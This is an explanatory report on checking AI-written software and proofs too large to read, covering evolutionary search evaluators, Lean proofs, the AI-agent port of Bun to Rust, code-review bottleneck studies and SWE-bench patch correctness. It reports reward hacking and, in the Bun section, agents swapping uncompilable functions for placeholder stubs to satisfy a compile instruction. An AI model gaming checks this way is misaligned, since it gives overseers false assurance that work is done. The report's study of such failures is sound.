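# Verifying evolved software and machine-written proofs that are too large for people to check

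## Evolved programs, machine-written proofs and the ways of checking them

Verification means establishing that a program does what it should or that a proof proves its stated theorem. People have always done much of this by reading. Programmers review one another's code, and referees go through a paper line by line before a journal publishes it. Language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, can now write programs and proofs faster than anyone can read them, and some of the results run to millions of lines. Anyone who wants to rely on such a result needs another way to check it, and the available checks differ considerably in what they establish.

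In this report, an *artefact* is a program, a proof, or a mathematical object, such as a network or an arrangement of spheres, that someone needs to trust. Some artefacts come from evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps those that score best. Others come from AI agents, which are language models that work on one task for hours or days, running their own code and revising their own drafts, usually without a population. It matters to the person checking an artefact whether the search already used the same check to find it, as evolutionary search does thousands of times by design.

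### How evolutionary search writes a program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how the method works. Its forerunner, FunSearch, evolved one short Python function at a time (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). AlphaEvolve can work on whole files of up to hundreds of lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

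The steps are easier to follow with an illustrative problem from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). Given 50 points, the problem is to join as many pairs as possible with lines without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines.

1. The user writes an *evaluator*, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, higher being better. Here it counts the lines in the network that the program produces and subtracts a penalty for every triangle and every loop of four. The user also supplies a seed program, with comments marking the parts that the system may change. The seed has to run but can be very crude, down to a function that returns a constant.
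2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and assembles their code and scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model replies with a proposed change, usually in the form of an exact passage to find and a new passage to put in its place. Applying the change to the parent gives a child program.
4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. If full evaluation is slow, the user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that poor candidates drop out early.
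5. The child goes into the database with its scores. High scorers are likelier to become parents, but the database also preserves some variety, so that the search does not settle too soon on an early favourite. The loop then returns to step 2.

The method can work even if most of the language model's proposals are nonsense, provided that the evaluator identifies the improvements. This tolerance for error makes the method attractive, but it also makes the results depend almost entirely on the evaluator.

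For many mathematical problems, the evolved program searches for the object the user wants rather than describing it directly. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. The final object often comes from a chain of such programs, each specialised for a different stage. These programs are hard to interpret, but anyone can examine the object itself. In generaliser mode, the user wants a single program that solves the problem for every size *n*, and the evaluator scores each program on a range of sizes.

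Ordinary software needs a more elaborate evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes one with three gates. The harness first checks the code for syntax errors and security violations without running it, and gives any program that fails a flat penalty, such as minus a trillion. It then runs *unit tests*, each of which checks that the program gives the expected result on one chosen input. It records the share of tests passed instead of requiring all of them, so the search can repair a broken program bit by bit. Finally, it measures speed, memory use or other qualities the user cares about, and combines all the results into one score for AlphaEvolve to maximise. The unit tests have therefore already helped to select the winning program before a person sees it. This kind of selection can also favour *reward hacking*, which means scoring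 well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task.

The method works only on problems for which people can write evaluators. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from its scope, and Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls the range of problems it can address "remarkably narrow". Google has nonetheless made it a commercial product. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced general availability to the company's cloud customers in July 2026.

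### Proofs written as code

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called *formalisation*. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, both the statement and the proof are code. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, give a small example from cryptography. A rule named `enc` scrambles a one-bit message *m* with a one-bit key *k*, returning 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ. The theorem is that scrambling twice with the same key gives back the message, or enc(enc(*m*, *k*), *k*) = *m* for every *m* and *k*. The proof is one line of instructions telling Lean to split the problem into its four cases and compute each. Lean expands the line into a fully explicit argument, and the *kernel*, a small program at the centre of the system, checks every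 step and accepts or rejects the argument. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a search routine or a language model wrote the instructions.

### Correct, checked and understood

Judging an artefact requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must do or prove. Specifications are harder to write than they look. For example, "the program returns a list in ascending order" is an incomplete specification of sorting, because a program that always returns an empty list, which counts as ordered, satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For a Lean proof, the specification is the theorem's statement. In evolutionary search, the evaluator stands in for the specification, and a program can raise its score without coming any closer to what the user meant.

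An artefact is *correct* if it meets its specification, whether or not anybody has examined it. It is *checked* if a definite procedure has examined and passed it. The word "checked" means little unless one names the procedure, because passing twenty unit tests supports a very different claim from passing a Lean kernel. An artefact is *understood* if somebody can explain why it works and what would break if part of it changed.

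An artefact can have one of these properties without the others. A program can be correct without ever having been tested, or pass every test and still be wrong. A referee can believe she understands an argument and still miss a gap in it. An artefact can also pass a very demanding check while nobody understands it. For example, proof checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, but the proof still had no conventional written explanation when Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* appeared.

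Users of evolved programs are often in a similar position, because a program's score alone does not show how the program achieved it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high score can come from a new algorithm, from retuning the constants of an old one, from recombining ideas the language model had already learned, or from overfitting to the evaluator. A user who only wants a denser packing of circles may not care how the program found it, so long as the packing is valid, but a mathematician probably will, because the method may be more valuable than the packing.

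### Why checking can be easier than finding

The obvious way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 10,403 is to try dividing it by each prime in turn. All 25 primes below 100 fail, and the twenty-sixth, 101, goes in exactly 103 times. Someone who is given the answer can check it with a single multiplication, 101 × 103 = 10,403. The gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it becomes enormous with longer numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but no published method would let ordinary computers recover a well-chosen pair from the product in any practical time.

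The two factors are a *certificate*, data delivered with a result that lets a simple program confirm it. Whoever checks the certificate does not need to know whether it came from a careful calculation, a lucky guess or an unreliable language model. The check does rely on a *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be right for its verdict to be right. Here that is the multiplication routine, the computer and the copying of the original number. Multiplying shows only that 101 and 103 are factors of 10,403, and showing that they are prime would take a separate check.

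Evolutionary search depends on the same asymmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues aim FunSearch at problems that are "easy to evaluate" though "hard to solve", such as the network of 50 points. A line may or may not join each of the 1,225 pairs of points, so there are 2^1,225 possible networks, a number with 369 digits. A program can check a single network in a moment by searching the 19,600 sets of three points for triangles, and the 1,225 pairs for two points that share at least two neighbours and so form a loop of four with them.

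The check confirms that this network has the stated number of lines and no forbidden loops. Inspecting it cannot show that no other network without forbidden loops has more lines, because that is a claim about all 2^1,225 possible networks.

### When "correct" means correct on every input

Most claims about software are more demanding than a claim about a single answer because they cover every possible input. A factoring program, for example, is correct only if it gives a right answer for every number that anyone might enter. Multiplying 101 by 103 confirms its answer for 10,403 but doesn't show what it will return for 10,405.

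Testing a program on every possible input is usually hopeless. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers, an ordinary size for a modern processor, has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years, and many programs accept inputs of any length. Analysing the code can't settle every case either. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

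The user of a factoring program does not have to trust it, because they can check each answer by multiplying the factors together. This approach works whenever every output includes a certificate, which is evidence that the output is correct, but much software produces none. For example, a program that decides who may open a file outputs only yes or no, and the answer alone does not show whether the decision was correct.

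The other way is to prove a claim for all inputs at once, as can be done for the scrambling rule. With a one-bit message and a one-bit key there are four possible inputs, so four unit tests are as conclusive as the proof. With 128 bits of each there are 2^256, and testing can reach only a tiny fraction of them. Freer and Subramanian's Lean proof for messages of any length is two lines long. It considers an arbitrary position in the message, where only four cases can arise, and what holds at an arbitrary position holds at every one. Such a proof is a certificate for a claim about every input, and the kernel can check it without going through the messages one by one.

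A person or program must find the proof, which may be far harder than writing the software. The trusted base now includes the kernel and the *axioms*, the statements that the system accepts without proof. The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the statement, which may not be the one its author meant. Freer and Subramanian call this possibility "specification risk" and leave that question to human readers.

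In search mode, AlphaEvolve produces a single object, which the evaluator can often check in full. In generaliser mode, it produces a program meant to work for every *n*, and a perfect score on the sizes tested does not show that the program is correct for other sizes.

### Five kinds of check

Checking invariants and expert refereeing are two of the substitutes for a full reading by the user. An *invariant* is a property that must hold for every input or at every step of a run, such as the rule that a transfer between two bank accounts never changes their combined total. Programmers can watch for violations while the program runs, or try to prove that none can occur. In expert refereeing, specialists do the reading instead of the user, and may concentrate on the parts where they expect problems.

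| Check | Claim it supports | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | The expected results and the code that compares them; for any wider claim, that untried inputs behave like the tried ones |
| Invariants | The property held in every run that someone monitored or, given a proof, holds in every possible run | The monitoring code or the proof; that the property covers what matters to the user |
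| An evaluator's score | The artefact reached this score under this evaluator | The evaluator's code and data; that a higher score means a better artefact, even after a long search for high scores |
| Expert refereeing | Competent readers looked for errors and found none that they could not resolve | The readers' skill, care and independence; that they read the parts where an error would lie |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The kernel, the axioms and the computer; that the formal statement means what people take it to mean |

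## When checking takes longer than producing

The main case for replacing reading with other checks is an argument about bottlenecks. It has three premises:

1. The output of automated search and AI agents grows with the computing power that people spend on it.
2. The amount that people can read carefully does not grow in the same way.
3. When all work has to pass through both stages, the slower stage limits how much of it people can accept.

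If this is right, extra computing power eventually only lengthens the queue of unread work. Field data broadly support the claims about output and reading. The argument is weakest in assuming that all work must pass through both stages, because software teams have often responded to the growing volume by accepting more code with little or no human review.

The argument applies less to evolutionary search than to AI agents. A search may produce thousands of candidates, but the evaluator discards nearly all of them and a person only has to read the winner. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three open-source evolutionary search systems on ten problems from computer-systems research, such as scheduling jobs and balancing loads. Each run took a few hours and cost at most about $30. The researchers say they easily understood the solutions, partly because the code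 being evolved was usually a small core of a larger system. Readability is already a problem with AI agents, and the researchers expect it to become one with evolutionary search once the tools start changing several components at a time.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and many of Bun's bugs came from memory that the program released too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having AI agents translate the whole program into Rust in May 2026, with himself as the only supervising engineer. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude were writing, reviewing and correcting code at once, producing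 up to 1,300 lines a minute. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral witness, although Bun's code is public.

The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Eleven days after the start, Sumner merged the Rust version into the project's main copy, where it replaced the Zig version.

Suppose a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour and works 2,000 hours a year. Reading the original 535,496 lines would take about 2,700 hours, or 1.3 working years. But whoever reviews a translation has to read the result, and the change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. Those would take the same reader about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years. The speed of 200 lines an hour is an assumption, and real speeds depend on the code and on what the reader is looking for, so it is worth trying other values.

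| Lines read per hour | Zig original (535,496 lines) | Merged Rust change (1,009,272 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,355 hours (2.7 years) | 10,093 hours (5.0 years) |
| 200 | 2,677 hours (1.3 years) | 5,046 hours (2.5 years) |
| 400 | 1,339 hours (0.7 years) | 2,523 hours (1.3 years) |
| 1,000 | 535 hours (0.3 years) | 1,009 hours (0.5 years) |

All of these rates are far too slow. One person would have to read more than 11,000 lines an hour, about three a second, to get through the merged change in eleven eight-hour days. At 200 lines an hour, it would take 57 people to read it in the same time.

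Sumner estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Reading every new line at 200 lines an hour would have taken two and a half person-years, using up most of the labour the agents saved.

### What Sumner relied on instead

The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could run against the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million comparisons between expected and actual results. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite had passed on six platforms. He confirmed by hand that the tests were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

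The test suite predated the port, which is an advantage over tests the agents might have written themselves. But the agents revised the code until the tests passed, so the same tests were used to guide the work and to judge it. This matters because agents can pass a check without doing the intended work. Earlier in the project, when Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they began replacing the functions that would not compile with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do the job. Sumner noticed this and changed the instructions.

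Every change also went to at least two AI reviewers. These were separate sessions of Claude that saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught serious faults, including one in code that compiled without errors. That code used a library to schedule a connection to close later, but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have kept using the freed memory and then freed it a second time.

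Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real differences between the Zig and Rust versions. He also read "a lot of the code" himself, but not all of it, comparing the two side by side.

The Rust compiler made some reading unnecessary. It rules out certain memory errors outside blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for operations the compiler cannot check. In July these blocks held about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines, which one person could read in 135 hours at 200 lines an hour. That would not be a complete review even of memory safety, since an unsafe block may depend on the code around it.

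Sumner says that in May he was not yet confident enough to release the merged code. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, began using the port on 17 June. Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy. The first stable release followed on 20 August, with *Bun 1.4* (2026).

### The faults that got through

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from lines that look the same in the two languages but behave differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, while Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of release builds, along with any code inside it. One such line registered a file for automatic refreshing during web development, so the feature worked in the debug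 build and broke in the release build.

Another regression came from an unfinished translation. The port contained a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. All 19 regressions had passed the compiler, the AI reviewers and more than a million test comparisons.

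Nineteen is a minimum, because it includes only the faults that someone had noticed. But Sumner lists 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version and not in the Rust version, although some of those fixes may come from work done after the merge. Prisma, a database company that uses Bun, ran one script on both versions, a simple case of differential testing. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the Zig version but peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds on the Rust version.

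Later release notes do not show how many faults the port introduced. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), which came out two weeks after the first stable release, fixes 202 issues, but that total may include old bugs and missing features as well as translation mistakes.

### What one company did when output doubled

Bun is a single project with an unusually good test suite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a whole software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the shared code.

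The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers compared each person's output before and after they started, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone at once, but it cannot fully remove the effect of people choosing when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

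Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI's own contribution was smaller, at 1.46 times in the preferred estimate of He and colleagues. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly bill for Claude Code rose twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The typical pull request also got larger, so this count understates the growth in code, but output clearly did not rise in proportion to computing.

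Reviewing capacity grew even more slowly. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment.

Human review was the slower stage, and keeping the old standard would have created a long queue. The company instead let much of the work skip human review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, so most of the extra work still went into the product.

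Studies of public code find something similar, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, much as they had in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. The rate fell most sharply among what the study calls "fleet operators", from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In another set of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review.

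### What flat revert rates show about quality

He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests as AI use grew. One might expect more reverts if less reading let many more faults through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

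This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. People would probably have reverted changes that obviously broke the product, and the study covers enough changes to show a large jump in reverts. It is much weaker evidence that quality held steady, because a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and decides to undo the whole change instead of patching it.

A steady revert rate could hide a decline. Suppose that 4 of every 100 changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, so the revert rate is 2%. If 8 of every 100 are faulty but developers catch and revert only a quarter, the rate is still 2%, although six faulty changes remain in the product instead of two. Less careful reading could plausibly cause both shifts, since reading prevents some faults from being merged and makes developers more familiar with the code, which helps them spot the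 rest.

The company's other figures do not rule this out. At April 2026 usage levels, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also note that the company's label for AI-written changes may favour safer work, and that their measures do not cover service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. Maintenance problems may take years to appear.

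### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for a bottleneck across a much larger population. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Comparisons within the same year would have been less reliable, because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

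The effects shrink as the measure moves from writing code to releasing a finished product. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but only 2.8 times as many commits (recorded sets of changes), 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. Suppose that the two inputs carry equal weight and that both start at 1. The output of the stage is then

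Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3),

where X is the incoming code and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If X doubles and H stays at 1, Y rises by 21%. If X becomes unlimited, Y still rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but any weights lead to some finite limit, as long as human effort has a share and stays fixed.

These results fit the bottleneck argument well, but they do not show that reading is the bottleneck. A commentary published by O'Reilly argues that software was already waiting on product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release procedures before AI made coding faster. Counting releases may also understate progress, because a team can put more changes into each release instead of releasing more often. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications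 in the major app stores but no increase in total use of new applications, and they cannot tell whether the extra ones are poor or users have yet to discover them.

### Automating the check

An obvious reply to the bottleneck argument is that if computers can write the code, they may also be able to check it, in which case checking capacity will grow with computing power too. MIT Sloan, summarizing research by Demirer and colleagues, draws the related lesson that the gains from AI depend on whether it also relieves the stages after the one it speeds up.

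An automated check can replace human reading only if it costs less and catches the producer's errors. AI review easily meets the first condition. Writing, reviewing and correcting the Bun port took about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices. A person would need 5,046 hours to read the result, so the computing for the whole port cost about $33 per hour of reading.

Independence is harder to achieve. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20 of every 100 faults. If a second reviewer had the same miss rate but its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the two together would miss only 4. But suppose the first model misreads 15 of those 20 every time, and misses the other 5 by chance from among the remaining 85. A second copy of the model would miss the same 15 and catch nearly all the others, so the pair would miss just over 15, and ten copies would still miss 15.

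Sumner's reviewers did not see the writer's instructions or reasoning, which should keep them from following the writer's line of thought, but they were the same model with the same training. Such reviewers would be expected to miss the regressions from lines that look alike in Zig and Rust, because a model that treats two lines as equivalent when translating them may well do so again when comparing them. A tired human reader might make the same mistake, so these cases do not prove that shared training was the cause.

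To measure the problem, researchers would need to give AI reviewers code with known faults, preferably ones that the same model had introduced, and count how many they miss. He and colleagues say that the evaluation of automated reviewers is only beginning. Their own figure of 84% is the share of pull requests that an AI reviewed, not the share of faults it caught. The Bun figures don't give a miss rate either, because Sumner doesn't report the total number of faults that the reviewers caught.

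Other automated checks are less likely to share a language model's mistakes. A compiler applies the same rules whoever wrote the code, and a test written before the port started does not depend on how an agent understood the port. Another check is *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes and other failures. After the merge, Sumner's team began continuously fuzzing the parts of Bun that interpret files and code. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, and the failures it found had led to about 15 pull requests.

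## What passing unit tests shows

When Bun's whole test suite passed, Sumner learned only that the Rust version gave the expected result for every input in the suite, on the six platforms where he ran it. If a programmer works out an expected result wrongly, a correct program will fail that test and a faulty one may pass. Test results also depend on the environment, since the same code can behave differently under another operating system or another version of a library.

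The following Python program is supposed to return True for leap years and False for all others:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Here `year % 4` means the remainder after dividing the year by 4. Suppose the tests expect False for 2023 and True for 1996, 2000 and 2024. The program passes all four, but it wrongly classifies 1900 and 2100 as leap years, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The tests include one century year, 2000, but the faulty rule gives the right answer for it.

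Anyone who knows the calendar well would also test 1900. Testers of a large program that nobody has read may not know which inputs are special cases like 1900.

### The rule of three

Testing on random inputs can support a claim about inputs that nobody tried. Let *p* be the probability that the program fails on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. It passes one such test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long run of passes is unlikely. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, one finds the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

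(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They stated the rule for *n* above 30.

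After 1,000 passes and no failures, the upper bound on the program's failure probability is 0.3%. A program with a failure probability of 0.3% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The true probability could be zero, but it could also be just under 0.3%, and a program that failed that often would fail nearly 3,000 times a day if it ran a million times a day. Halving the bound takes twice as many tests, so showing very high reliability takes a great many of them.

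The leap-year program gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400, so *p* is 0.75% if the test years come at random from a full 400-year cycle. The chance that 400 random tests all miss the fault is 0.9925^400, or 4.9%. If they all miss it, the rule of three gives an upper bound on *p* of 3/400, which is also 0.75%.

### Which assumptions search breaks

The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use. If the test years are drawn only from 1901 to 2099, the leap-year program passes any number of tests. Those passes are adequate evidence for a payroll system, but not for a catalogue of birth records from 1900. Ordinary unit tests break the assumption because programmers choose the inputs by hand. A good tester who picks 1900 will find the fault much faster than random testing would, but there is no formula for converting passes on hand-picked inputs into a failure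 rate.

The tests must also be independent. A thousand tests that exercise the same few lines in the same way provide little more evidence than one. Bun's suite made about 1.39 million comparisons, but they were neither random nor independent, so applying the rule to them would give a meaningless figure, a failure probability below one in 460,000.

The final assumption is that the tests did not shape the program. A clean run is evidence because a bad program would probably have failed somewhere. But a search that continues until every test passes ends with a clean run whatever the value of *p*. In the extreme case, the program stores the expected answers in a table and fails on nearly everything else. Evolutionary search breaks the assumption when test results count towards the score. So does an AI agent that edits its code until the tests pass, as in the Bun port. A person who picks the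 one candidate in fifty that passes also breaks it, to a lesser degree.

Search also makes an unrepresentative test suite more dangerous. A human programmer usually tries to preserve features that have no tests, but a search that rewards only passing tests can remove them without lowering the program's score.

Held-out tests, which the search never used, make the rule of three valid again if their inputs are random and realistic. But if the program fails and the developer feeds the failures back into the search, those tests have helped shape the next version, so any claim about that version needs new tests.

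### Code coverage and mutation testing

One of two common ways to judge a test suite is *code coverage*, the share of the program's lines or branches that run during the tests. It helps programmers find code that no test has run, where any fault would go undetected. It doesn't measure whether the tests checked what the code did, and it can't reveal missing code. A single test gives the leap-year function full coverage because its only instruction runs every time, even though the function lacks the century rule.

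*Mutation testing* means planting small faults in a program, one at a time, and rerunning the tests to see whether any fail. In the leap-year program, changing the 4 to an 8 makes the test for 1996 fail. Changing the 4 to a 2 makes the program call every even year a leap year, but all four tests still pass. Adding a test for 2022 would catch this fault. Test suites are usually measured by the share of planted faults they catch, although some changes don't affect a program's behaviour, so no test could catch them.

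Mutation testing therefore measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code as written. Changing numbers and symbols in the faulty leap-year function would probably never reveal that the century rule is missing. The method reveals more when a correct version is available. Deleting the century rule from a correct function leaves all four original tests passing, which shows that the suite needs a test for a year like 1900.

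In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a *patch*, a change meant to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests on the patch that come from the developers' original fix, which the agent has not seen. Yu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests. In 190 tasks, the model's initial tests rejected at least one patch that the original tests had accepted. Adding tests for relevant lines of code that the tests had not yet run raised the number to 198. Planting plausible faults in the correct fix, and writing tests to catch them, raised it to 251. The tests were apparently already running most of the relevant code, so the larger gain came from checking its behaviour more closely.

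### Repairs that removed the feature

Early research on automatic program repair showed that a search steered by tests can produce incorrect patches. GenProg evolved edits to a faulty program, scoring each candidate by the number of tests it passed. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 defects.

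For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some test scripts had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally signals success. Scripts that also checked the output would have caught these errors.

For the other 18 defects, GenProg had produced patches that passed the tests, but only 2 of these defects had a correct patch. Of the 110 patches that gave correct outputs on the test inputs, 104 were equivalent to a single edit that deleted functionality. For example, if a program crashes on a certain kind of image, a patch can stop the crash by removing the code that reads such images. The patch passes if no test checks that the program can still open them. Some of GenProg's patches removed useful features, and some introduced new security vulnerabilities.

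Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can do little except remove or bypass code. It produced test-passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, more than GenProg in both cases. They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, with tests that exposed the bad patches, and it found no patches. The better tests ruled out the wrong patches but did not enable GenProg to find correct ones. GenProg also had little to guide its search, because the unpatched program usually passed all but one of the tests.

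### Wrong patches that pass

Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, and they can't see SWE-bench's tests. Passing the tests should therefore be better evidence that a patch is correct than it is in an evolutionary search, but wrong patches still pass.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied the passing patches of three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original fix. When they also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference need not be an error, since a task may have several acceptable solutions. They inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of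 them certainly wrong. From these results, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

One of these patches closely resembles GenProg's deletions. A mathematics library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with a certain setting turned off. The AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. This removed the false report, but with the setting off, the library would now accept imaginary coordinates.

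Yu and colleagues found a higher rate, 19.8%. Their stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked systems on the benchmark. In one task, the program had to give a database password to a function that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches that would have failed on a numeric one passed. When Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand, they classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

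In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the developers' fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests. Leaving out these tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. On the same 11,041 patches, the additional tests from *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, had rejected only 105. The measured number of wrong patches thus depends heavily on how thorough the added tests are, and a low count may only mean that those tests were weak too.

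These percentages are the share of passing patches that were wrong. The *false-pass rate* is instead the probability that a wrong patch passes, and calculating it also requires the number of wrong patches that the tests rejected.

### Right patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct work, which makes agents look worse than they are. Most of the problems OpenAI found in its audits of coding benchmarks were of this kind, so its headline figures are not estimates of how many wrong patches pass.

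OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features it didn't mention. One task was to make a tool use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different function name would fail.

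OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, even if every unaudited task is sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, had said it was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Overly strict tests can also favor models that remember the solutions. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some of them. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that the project had probably added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that an equally able programmer would fail. Hiding the tests from an agent therefore does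 not guarantee a held-out check.

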